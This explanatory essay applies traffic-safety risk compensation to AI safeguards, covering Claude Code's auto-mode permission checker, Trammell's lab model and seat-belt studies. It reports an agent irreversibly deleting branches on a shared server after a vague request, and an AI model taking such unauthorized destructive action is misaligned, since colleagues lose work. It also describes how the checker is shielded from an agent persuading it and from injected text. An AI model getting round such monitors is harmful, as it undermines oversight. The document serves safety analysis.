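# Risk compensation when users expect AI to block their dangerous requests

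## What risk compensation means and how AI systems check requests

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to behave less carefully when they feel better protected. The idea comes largely from research on road safety, where researchers worried that drivers with better brakes would drive faster. AI systems refuse some requests, warn about others and block some of the actions that would follow, and a user who counts on these checks may likewise be less careful about what they ask for.

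One example comes from the AI company Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer questions. A user asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Programmers keep some branches on their own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues, and the user did not specify which to clean up or how old they had to be. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched a group of them and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as a case that a newer safeguard would block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

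Anthropic does not report what the user had in mind. If they wrote so loosely because they trusted that something would stop the agent before it did damage, the case helps distinguish several ideas that are easy to confuse.

### Related ideas about protection and carelessness

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) defines risk compensation as road users' tendency to adapt their behaviour to changes that they perceive as improving safety. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. In the branches case, a user who would once have typed "delete my local branches that are already merged" types four words now that a safeguard is switched on. Risk compensation requires a change in behaviour in response to perceived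 safety, so someone who has always written vaguely is not compensating, and neither is someone who grows vaguer because the agent has become better at guessing.

People compensate for risk according to how safe they feel, and that feeling may be mistaken. The traffic psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix summarises, separated objective safety from subjective safety and argued that danger grows when subjective safety rises faster than objective safety. For an AI safeguard (any part of the system meant to stop a harmful result), objective safety corresponds to the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests or actions that it stops. The miss rate is the share that it lets through. Subjective safety corresponds to the believed catch rate, which is what the user assumes the catch rate to be. A user who types "clean up old branches" acts on the believed catch rate, but the actual catch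 rate determines how likely the safeguard is to stop a harmful deletion.

The Peltzman effect is the loss of some or all of a safety measure's expected benefit through risk compensation. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American vehicle safety rules had not lowered the highway death rate. Vrolix describes Peltzman's model, in which a driver wants both safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity: speed, thrills, and less attention to the road. A safety device reduces the risk that each unit of intensity adds, so the driver chooses more of it. The driver usually still ends up safer than before, but by less than the engineers predicted. The model doesn't determine how much of the gain disappears. The share that disappears is the offset, and an offset above 100% would mean that the safeguard does net harm. If a safeguard should have prevented ten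 lost branches a year but prevents only seven because instructions have become vaguer, the offset is 30%. Compensation is the user's behavior, and the Peltzman effect is the resulting loss of benefit, so users can compensate a good deal with little loss if the safeguard catches nearly everything that their extra carelessness produces.

Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. The psychologist Gerald Wilde held that people continually compare the risk they feel with a target level they accept, and act to close the gap, as a thermostat does with temperature. On this view, a user whose target was one lost branch a year would grow more careless after the safeguard arrived until they were again losing one branch a year. Changes in behavior would cancel almost all of the benefit of any safeguard, and people would become safer for long only if their target changed. Vrolix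 reports two main objections. Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it, and his theory concerns the accident rate of a whole population, which does not carry over easily to one person's choices. One can accept risk compensation and reject homeostasis, and Vrolix finds something close to that in the traffic literature.

Moral hazard means taking risks when others bear the losses. The term comes from insurance. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that an insured person makes all the effort of being careful but gets only part of the benefit, because the insurer covers some of the losses, and therefore takes too little care. Similarly, if the branches on the server belong to the user's colleagues, a vague instruction saves the user a minute, but the colleagues lose their work if the safeguard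 misses the deletion. This doesn't require a false sense of security, since the user may know that the safeguard could fail and still not bother to be precise. A user who endangers only their own files may well be compensating, but this is not moral hazard.

Parra and Winter add that moral hazard, strictly speaking, requires a contract between the two sides. A factory that pollutes a town's river has no contract with the people who drink from it, so economists call the harm an externality. An employee does have a contract with an employer, but no contract can specify how carefully the employee must word each instruction to an agent. Careless prompting at work therefore fits the strict definition, while damage to a stranger's data does not. Parra and Winter call the boundary "tenuous", however.

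Automation complacency and automation bias concern how people check a machine's work. Complacency is checking too little because the machine usually performs well. Suppose the agent shows the user the list of branches it is about to delete and waits for approval. The user has approved forty such lists without trouble, is halfway through an email, and approves this one unread. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the email does here.

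Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of one's own judgement. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, no warning appears beside the list of branches, so the user assumes the branches are safe to delete. In a commission error, people follow the machine's recommendation without checking other information, or even when other information contradicts it. For example, the agent labels the branches "merged, safe to delete", and the user agrees even though the list shows that a colleague made a change that morning.

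Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Risk compensation can overlap with them too, as when a user stops reading the lists because a second system now checks them. But complacency can develop without any safeguard, because of the agent's own good record, and a user can make all of these checking errors without asking for anything riskier than before.

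### Three kinds of dangerous request

Some dangerous requests are careless or vague, and the danger comes from what the user left unspecified. "Clean up old branches" is one example. In another, from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Other requests are knowingly risky. The user sees what could go wrong and wants the result anyway, as in "delete every branch older than a month, we'll sort it out later". Other requests are meant to harm, such as when a departing employee wants to delete the team's work or a stranger wants help breaking into a server.

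Risk compensation fits careless and knowingly risky requests far better than malicious ones. Peltzman's model, in which a driver trades safety against something else the driver values, explains why. Careless users also value saving effort, and knowingly risky users value a quick result. Both would be sorry to lose the wrong branches, so a safeguard gives them protection, some of which they can give up for ease or speed. Malicious users want the loss, so for them a safeguard is only an obstacle. A better safeguard makes their attempt less worthwhile, and they are likely to give up, reword the request or go to another tool. They may try many times if refusals have no consequences for them, but that is a problem of weak deterrence and calls for other remedies.

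A careless request need not involve risk compensation. For example, a beginner who has never heard of branches on a shared server may ask for a clean-up without thinking about protection. Under Hedlund's conditions, which Vrolix sets out for road users, compensation is plausible only when people notice the safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to behave differently, and are free to do so. Users of a coding agent are free to word their instructions as they like, and saving time is enough of a motive. It is much less certain whether they notice the safeguard and what they think it does.

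### What can stop a request

Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but it needs something in the wording or context that looks objectionable. Refusal is therefore a defence mainly against users who mean harm. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't look objectionable, and it would help more if the model asked which branches the user meant. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode, described in the next part, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them.

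Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check text entering or leaving the main model. An input filter can stop a request before the model answers, and an output filter can stop an answer before the user receives it. Claude Code uses such a filter on the files and web pages the agent reads, to look for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted there to hijack the agent. The filter adds a warning when it finds something suspicious, but it doesn't protect against the user's own carelessness.

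A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve an action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. This helps because only the user knows what "old branches" meant. But after many prompts, people develop approval fatigue and approve by habit, without reading. Largely because of this fatigue, Anthropic built a permission checker, a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place.

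Sandboxes and undo limit harm without judging the request. A sandbox restricts what the agent's actions can reach, so an agent with no connection to the shared server cannot delete anything on it, however badly the user words the request. Anthropic points out that each new capability must be configured and that any task requiring the network breaks the isolation. Undo, in the form of backups or a version history, makes damage reversible but does not make mistakes less likely. Traffic researchers have suggested that drivers adapt more to measures that prevent crashes, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make them less severe, such as airbags. Undo may still lead users to take more risks, because a user who has restored a file once knows that it can be done again, whereas most drivers never notice their airbag.

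### How a permission checker works

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used permission checker. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026 (Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default, except in some organisations with special settings, so many users have a permission checker they did not choose.

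The software handles each action the agent proposes in a fixed order. It first applies the user's own rules, which can make certain commands always run, always need approval or never run. While auto mode is on, it suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise bypass the checker. Next, it automatically allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, except in a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including commands that change something outside the project.

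The checker works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows an action, it runs. If the filter flags it, the same model reviews the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully, and makes the final decision. This saves time and computation because most actions never need the second stage. The second stage also clears many harmless actions that the filter flagged out of caution.

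The checker receives only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's past and proposed actions, excluding simple look-ups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text in them cannot reach the checker directly. There are small exceptions. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software sends the checker information about whether any such work exists.

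The checker uses this material to establish the authorization scope, the set of things that the user has allowed the agent to change. Some prohibitions, such as the one on sending private data outside the organisation, hold whatever the user says. Others do not apply if the user has asked for the specific action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" (the repository, where the project's code is stored) does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history that colleagues share, but "force-push this branch" does. The checker still blocks the force-push if the user writes only "you can force-push" without naming the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. Users can also narrow the scope, since the checker treats "don't push" as a reason to block until a later message lifts it.

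Under these rules, the agent's listing of the branches would pass because it only reads information. The deletion on the shared server would go to the checker because it changes something outside the project folder. The fast filter would flag it, and the reasoning step would then block it because the deletion is irreversible, the user never named those branches, and the request could just as well have meant the user's own machine. The agent would receive the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return.

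The agent and the checker both rely on the user's words, the agent as instructions and the checker as evidence of consent. At the feature's launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checker may still allow some risky actions, and its first example was a case where the user's intent is ambiguous.

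## When a safeguard is cancelled out by careless use

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans set out a simple way to measure how much of a safety measure's benefit survives once people change their behaviour. Engineers estimate how much safer a change would make the roads if everybody went on behaving exactly as before. Evans relates the actual change to this expected one by a feedback parameter, f:

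actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

Suppose a permission checker would cut accidental deletions by 80% if users kept wording their requests as before. If f = 0, deletions fall by the full 80%. If f is between −1 and 0, they fall by less; at f = −0.25, for instance, they fall by 60%. At f = −1, deletions are as common as before the checker. Below −1, the safeguard does net harm, and at f = −1.5 there are 40% more deletions than without it. The offset is −f, so f = −0.25 is an offset of 25%.

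People may also become more careful, which makes f positive. Evans thought that fastening a seat belt might remind drivers that crashes happen. Partly for this reason, he disliked the term "risk compensation", which suggests a narrower range of responses than he found and implies that researchers already know the cause. His f describes the outcome without explaining it. Researchers can find its value only by observing what happens once a safety measure is in use, and usually with great difficulty.

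### A model of careless requests

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose users of a coding agent can word each request carefully or loosely. Loose wording saves time but sometimes leads the agent to delete something it shouldn't. A checker blocks some of these deletions, and the agent then finds a safer way to do the job, so the user still saves time.

Suppose a checker stops a share c of bad deletions, and a user believes it stops a share b. Without the checker, each loose request has an expected loss L, the chance of a bad deletion multiplied by the damage. With the checker, the user expects to lose only (1 − b) × L.

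The user words loosely wherever the time saved is worth more than the expected loss. When the expected loss falls, more requests pass that test. How many more depends on how much time the remaining requests would save, and the simplest assumption is that a fall of 1% in the expected loss always adds about e% to the number of loose requests. If there were N of them before the checker arrived, there are now

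N × (1 − b)^(−e)

At e = 0 the user doesn't respond at all. At e = 1, halving the expected loss doubles the number of loose requests.

The checker misses a share 1 − c of the resulting bad deletions, so total harm is now N × (1 − b)^(−e) × (1 − c) × L. Without the checker it was N × L. Dividing one by the other gives the harm with the safeguard relative to the harm without it:

R = (1 − c) / (1 − b)^e

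The real catch rate appears only in the numerator, and the believed rate only in the denominator. The table below shows the results for a checker that actually catches 80% of bad deletions.

| Believed catch rate (b) | Strength of response (e) | Loose requests, relative to before | Harm, relative to before (R) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody knows of the checker) | any | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | −0.31 |
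| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.87 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 1 | 20 | 4 | −4.75 |

We can get f for a correct belief with e = 0.5 by comparing the expected and actual cuts in harm. If nobody changed their wording, harm would fall to 0.2, an expected cut of 80%. The actual cut is about 55%. Dividing 55 by 80 gives 0.69, which is 1 + f, so f is about −0.31.

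A safeguard that users don't know about delivers its full expected benefit, because they don't become less careful in response to it. This agrees with the traffic evidence, where Evans found no case of road users responding measurably to a safety change that was invisible to them. A permission checker is harder to hide, because users are likely to notice when it blocks something they wanted.

Mistaking an 80% catch rate for 95% does more damage than the gap suggests, because harm in the model depends on the ratio of the actual miss rate to the believed one. The user believes that the checker misses 5% of bad deletions when it misses 20%, which doubles the harm at e = 0.5 and quadruples it at e = 1. Overrating a safeguard by fifteen percentage points matters more the better the safeguard is. With a weaker safeguard, where users think a 20% catch rate is 35%, harm rises by only about 11% at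 e = 0.5.

Users can cancel the benefit even when they know the catch rate exactly. In that case b equals c, and the formula reduces to R = (1 − c)^(1 − e). Harm falls if e is below 1 and rises if e is above 1. If e is exactly 1, harm stays the same however good the checker is.

Researchers disagree about whether sensible people ever respond that strongly. In the economic models that Evans reviewed, a "rational" driver always keeps some of the added safety. According to *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010), the economist Kip Viscusi thought that a net increase in accidents was possible in theory but unlikely unless people misjudged the probabilities. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) derives precise conditions for a net increase and finds that people who dislike risk more offset a larger share of the benefit. In the illustration,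 misjudgement alone must be severe to cause net harm. With e = 0.5 and a real catch rate of 80%, users must believe the catch rate is above 96%.

The formula fails as b approaches 1 because it implies that a user who believes the checker is perfect would make infinitely many loose requests, when real users have a limited amount of work to hand over. The model also treats c as fixed, although vaguer requests may be harder for a checker to judge.

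Another objection is that people don't calculate like this. Evans found it hard to imagine a drunk driver deliberately speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45, and he noticed that people who amble to their cars after work don't seem desperate to save seconds. Someone who types "clean up old branches" is probably not weighing expected losses either. This is a good objection to the account of how users decide, but a weaker one to the formula, which requires only a stable relation between what users believe and how often they word requests loosely. Habit could produce that relation as well as calculation could.

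### Safety as a discount on capability

The economist Philip Trammell, in *notes on risk compensation* (2024), applied similar reasoning to the companies that build AI. In his model, people outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable its system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The system avoids an existential catastrophe with probability exp(−C/S), which falls as C rises and, for any given C, increases with S. A catastrophe is worth zero to the lab, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. The lab chooses the C that maximizes its expected payoff.

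The lab chooses capability C = S − k, where S is the amount of safety work, or builds no AI if S is smaller than k. Once S exceeds k, the lab responds to each extra unit of safety work by adding a unit of capability. If k = 0, meaning the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. The added capability then fully offsets the safety work, as in the illustration when beliefs are correct and e = 1.

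Trammell thinks k is more typically above zero, in which case safety work backfires. If k = 1, the lab builds nothing when S is 1 or less, and survival is certain. At S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47%.

Trammell explains this with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Safety work is like making carrots cheaper, rather than potatoes, because a lab that builds nothing is already safe and gains nothing from it, while a lab with an ambitious system gains a great deal. The lab may use that gain to pursue still more capability.

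The result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. Trammell adds a ceiling, the level of capability the lab would choose if it had no safety concerns. Compensation is weak when the lab is already near this ceiling and strong when fear of an accident keeps it far below. If k = 1 and the ceiling is 3, the lab reaches it at S = 4. Doubling safety work to S = 8 then raises the chance of survival from 47% to 69%, because the lab has no use for more capability.

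Early safety work in aviation seems to have led to more crashes by making flying popular. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Later work greatly reduced crashes per flight, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money. Trammell contrasts this with NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race and the evidence for compensation is especially strong.

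The same condition applies to people who use a coding agent. Someone who already words every request loosely and never reads a command has little care left to give up, so adding a checker is almost entirely beneficial. But someone who still inspects each command could become much less careful once a checker is in place.

Trammell also considers labs that misjudge the risk. A lab that always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have will build something more dangerous, but this constant error doesn't change whether further safety work helps or harms. Compensation becomes stronger when the lab overestimates how much the *additional* work achieves. For an AI product, this suggests that exaggerating an improvement increases compensation for it more than a general, long-standing faith in the product does.

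One reader of the essay doubted that AI developers were holding back for the sake of safety. If they move as fast as they can regardless, safety work has no restraint to weaken. The same reader argued that much safety work, such as testing how dangerous systems are, helps people agree on the risks, which would be useful even if compensation were strong. Trammell replied that he did not know whether compensation was a large effect for AI, and edited his introduction to say so. He guessed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but that there was a good chance they would show more as systems became more powerful and dangerous. He thought that if most safety work did resemble testing, that was a reason to keep it that way.

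Another reader thought that labs and safety researchers want much the same things and disagree mainly about the facts. Trammell accepted that the factual disagreement might be the larger difference, but believed that their preferences differed too. He said that risk compensation depends on whether they disagree about how effective extra safety work is.

A more technical objection was that some useful kinds of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, whereas in the model any capability above zero carries some risk. Trammell answered that one can measure capability from the highest level that is still completely safe. He also tried a different survival function, 1 − C²/S, in which the danger starts more gradually. With k = 0, the lab again fully offsets any increase in S, and the chance of survival stays at two thirds.

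The objection about restraint seems the most important of these, because it concerns the condition the whole result depends on. In the model, a careful decision-maker with correct beliefs can undo a safety measure completely. Whether anyone is in that position is an empirical question, and Trammell expects compensation to be usually only partial. He notes that safety efforts whose effects have been measured mostly seem to help, and that people take time to respond, so the risk is lower in the meantime.

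*AI Safety* (2024) considers failures that get worse the longer they take to arrive. Its example is a climber who will fall sooner or later. Chalk improves her grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall does more damage. An AI safety measure could likewise make the first serious failure worse by postponing it until the system is more powerful. This argument requires some strong assumptions, above all that the failure will come anyway. A milder version occurs in everyday use when a user whose agent has never gone wrong gives it steadily more important work, so that a first failure would do more damage.

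### Who gains and who loses

A user who relaxes because of a safeguard can have more accidents and still be better off, because being careful takes effort. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) gives a numerical example in which an accident causes a loss of 10 units. At the level of care that suits the person best, the chance of an accident is 20%, so the expected loss is 2. The effort of being careful is equivalent to losing another 5, for a total of 7. A safety measure then reduces the loss from an accident to 9. The person takes less care and the chance of an accident rises to 30%, which raises the expected loss to 2.7. But the effort falls to 4.05, so the total falls to 6.75.

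In this example the measure should have cut the expected loss by 10%, but the loss rose by 35%, so f is −4.5, an offset of 450%. The person is still better off, and gains more than if they had stayed as careful as before. Someone who looked only at the accident figures would miss this benefit and call the measure a disaster.

This holds only if the person judges the risk correctly. In the illustration with the checker, an overconfident user goes on wording requests loosely until the time saved is worth only 5% of L, although the real expected loss is 20% of L, four times as much. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz show that, because of such errors, people can be better off in a *less* safe environment. They assume that people underestimate some levels of risk more than others, so added safety can lead them into a range where their judgement is poor. In their numerical example, this happens only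 within a narrow band of conditions, so the example is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

Other people can end up worse off even when the user judges everything correctly. Hoy and Polborn change their example so that a person's own care has 30% of the influence on their chance of an accident and everybody else's care has 70%. The cost of an accident again falls from 10 to 9, and everyone takes a little less care. This time the total cost to each person rises from 1.45 to 1.535, so a free safety measure has made everyone worse off. Nobody can gain by being more careful alone.

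Another example from the same paper is close to a catch rate. A treatment protects some people completely and does nothing for the rest, and nobody knows which group they are in. As the treatment protects a larger share of people, everyone takes less care. The improvement can then leave everyone worse off, but only if people's carelessness affects others.

With a coding agent, the loss may fall mainly on colleagues. Suppose the checker catches 80% of bad deletions among the user's own files but only 40% of those among colleagues' files, and the user knows the first figure and considers only their own losses. At e = 0.5, they make about 2.2 times as many loose requests. Their own losses still fall by 55% and they save time, so they are acting rationally and would be right to say that the checker works well for them. But their colleagues' losses rise by about a third.

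Peltzman expected something similar on the roads, with more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* rejects his conclusions as unwarranted. The prediction may also depend on the kind of protection. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (Traynor, 2003) argues that harm to others rises when a measure reduces the user's loss in each accident, and falls when it reduces the number of accidents. An undo function that restores only the user's own files would then be more worrying than a checker that blocks bad deletions wherever they occur.

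Hoy and Polborn are less sure that preventing accidents is enough. Better brakes may give drivers more reason to pay attention, since they can do more when they spot a danger. Rumble strips wake drivers who drift off the road, but may lead them to take fewer rest breaks. A checker is more like rumble strips if users rely on it instead of thinking about what the agent should delete.

Deciding whether a measure is worthwhile therefore means counting these losses separately from the user's gain. Gossner and Picard (2005), in *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis*, do this for road safety, where careless drivers pass some of their losses on to other people through insurance. They start with the benefit a measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour, then subtract the extra insured losses that drivers cause by adapting. If the measure costs less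 than what remains, it can benefit some people without making anyone worse off.

Employers face the same problem when they pay people to check an AI system's work. People can rely on the system too much without holding any false belief. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI system's answer, even knowing that their own answer would more likely be right, if the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to them. Because the employer bears the cost of the errors that get through, it may offer more money for accurate work. But *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

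## What happened with seat belts, safety caps and other protections

Researchers have to measure how much of a safety measure's benefit people offset by taking more risks, because a theoretical model can't settle it. Most of these measurements come from road safety. Sam Peltzman made the first large attempt in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), after American rules from the mid-1960s required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. He summarised the technical literature on how many lives such devices could save, explained why economic theory suggested those estimates might be too high, and estimated the rules' effect on the death rate.

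Peltzman had to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. According to Vrolix, he took American accident data from 1947 to 1972 and related the death rate before regulation to alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a trend over time. He used this relationship to project a death rate for the regulated years, then compared it with the actual deaths. He recalled in a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his research assistant made the comparison and couldn't find any benefit.

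Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In Evans's terms, f was −1, a complete offset. Peltzman also found that accidents damaging only property had increased and that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. He argued that drivers now crashed more often but were hurt less in each crash, so about as many of them died as before.

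However, he calculated the offset without observing any drivers, as the gap between the lives the devices should have saved and the lives they seemed to save. The same gap could appear without drivers becoming more reckless if the engineers were too optimistic or the projected death rate was too low. Most of the debate that followed was about that projection.

### Re-analyses of Peltzman's result

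*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains Joksch's criticism and Peltzman's reply. Joksch thought that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. He reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction, which was what Peltzman had used them for. He also pointed out that Peltzman's comparisons between places disagreed with his results over time on several important factors.

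A year later, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson argued that the standards did reduce deaths, citing data Peltzman had not considered. He also rejected the theory of driver behaviour behind Peltzman's result, finding no empirical support for it.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, kept Peltzman's general approach but extended the data to 1981 and allowed for changes he had ignored, including the average weight of cars and the shares of truck traffic and of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found signs that drivers had become more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars. They concluded that the engineering benefits "swamp" the behavioural response. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's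 Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

Garbacz's findings varied across datasets. Vrolix describes Garbacz's later work on seat belts in New Zealand, where belt use seemed to reduce deaths among car occupants about twice as much as deaths among all road users. This suggests that additional deaths among people outside cars offset part of the benefit. In American data for 1987, Garbacz found no significant effect of belt laws on total deaths, but more deaths outside cars. Such different results from one economist make it hard to put much weight on any single estimate of this kind.

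Peltzman came to much the same view of his own work. In the interview he called the 1975 paper "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree about how large the response is in particular cases. This is a fair description of Crandall and Graham, but not of Robertson. Peltzman also objected to being taken for an opponent of seat belts, and said he had never told anyone not to wear one.

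The long decline in road deaths makes these comparisons harder. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, pointed out that progress without regulation often brings the benefits a regulation was meant to bring, only more slowly. The American rate of road deaths fell by about 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. A safety rule introduced at almost any time in that period would have been followed by a lower death rate even if it had no effect. Researchers can therefore credit the rule only with the difference between the actual fall and the fall they guess would have happened without it.

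Complete offsets are clearly not the general rule. Evans listed 24 safety changes and found that most values of f were not −1, the value for a complete offset. He considered this enough to refute risk homeostasis. Defenders of the theory can always answer that the accident rate fell because people's target level of risk had fallen. But Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports that the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik objected that a theory that allows this answer can explain any finding.

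### Seat belts

Seat belts reduce front-seat occupants' risk of death by 40–50% on average, according to research that Vrolix summarises. If belts make drivers reckless, occupants should lose some of this benefit, and people outside the car should be hurt more often, because the belt doesn't protect them from the riskier driving.

Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers on 31 January 1983. At Parliament's request, Harvey and Durbin examined monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for traffic, petrol prices and the season. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%. Deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, but Harvey and Durbin did not blame belts alone. In 1991 Graham and William Evans found a similar pattern in the United States. Deaths in cars fell by about 8% after belt laws, close to the engineers' prediction. But deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians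 and 14.3% among cyclists in states where the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

Leonard Evans read the evidence differently. He found that deaths had fallen about as much as expected, after allowing for how many people started wearing belts and for the most dangerous drivers being the least likely to start. In field studies, drivers compelled by law to wear belts behaved as non-wearers would be expected to. On a test track, drivers who put on a belt or took one off didn't systematically change their speed. He estimated that f was between −0.1 and 0.2, which means belts deliver between 90% and 120% of their expected benefit.

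Other experiments found that people drove less cautiously after putting on a belt. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a course, and those who started without a belt and then put one on sped up significantly. In the Netherlands, Janssen observed drivers on 105 kilometres of motorway. People who normally drove unbelted went faster when he made them wear a belt, and in a follow-up study new wearers were still driving faster and following other cars more closely. In both experiments, the people who sped up had only just started wearing a belt, whereas someone who has worn one for twenty years may not think of it as protection at all.

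Maheshri and Winston have recently reopened the question. Crash tests and studies of accident reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40–60%, but studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. Maheshri and Winston prefer the lower figure because accident reports include only people who crashed, so they can't show whether belts lead drivers to crash more often. They add that between 2000 and 2023 belt use in America rose from about 70% to 92%, while road deaths fell by only about 2%.

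If a belt reduced each wearer's risk by 45% and nothing else had changed, the rise in belt use should have cut deaths by about 14%. Deaths fell by about 2%, which is what we would expect if a belt reduced the risk by 10%. Maheshri and Winston concede that much else changed in those years, but they find it hard to name anything that could have hidden so large a benefit.

Other factors explain part of the difference between 45% and 10%, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as an offset, which would put f at about −0.8. Cautious people are more likely to wear belts, so some of the benefit attributed to belts in accident reports comes from their wearers' caution. At least one of the statewide studies also measured the effect of a belt law rather than of wearing a belt, and a law changes the habits of only some drivers. Evans's range may still be too optimistic, since it rests partly on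 the kind of crash data that Maheshri and Winston criticise, but belts save lives even by their figure.

### Brakes, airbags and racing cars

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. Researchers could test antilock brakes much better than seat belts, because they could give them to some drivers and not to others. A Munich taxi company had otherwise identical cars with and without antilock brakes, and researchers assigned drivers to them at random. This avoided the problem with most road statistics, which is that more cautious drivers can choose the safer cars.

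The taxis with antilock brakes had no fewer accidents than those without. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, looked less far ahead and more often forced other road users to react suddenly. The taxis also had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Measured by accidents, f was about −1. Evans noted that the accidents the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected.

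Taxi drivers in Oslo responded to antilock brakes in a similar way. Those with the brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8, a difference of about eight metres at 50 kilometres an hour. In Canada, Grant and Smiley tested 81 drivers and found that those who had experienced the extra control of antilock brakes drove faster through curves than those who hadn't.

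Not all of the lost benefit came from carelessness. In accident data from five American states, Evans and Gerrish found that cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The likely reason for the rear collisions is that a car with better brakes stops sooner than the driver behind expects. On dry roads, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front, which Evans and Gerrish suspected was due to greater risk-taking.

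Researchers can rarely measure the size of the response directly, but Evans and Herman did so with a car whose acceleration they could restrict. They recorded the last moment at which a driver waiting at a junction would still cross in front of an approaching car. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the gain.

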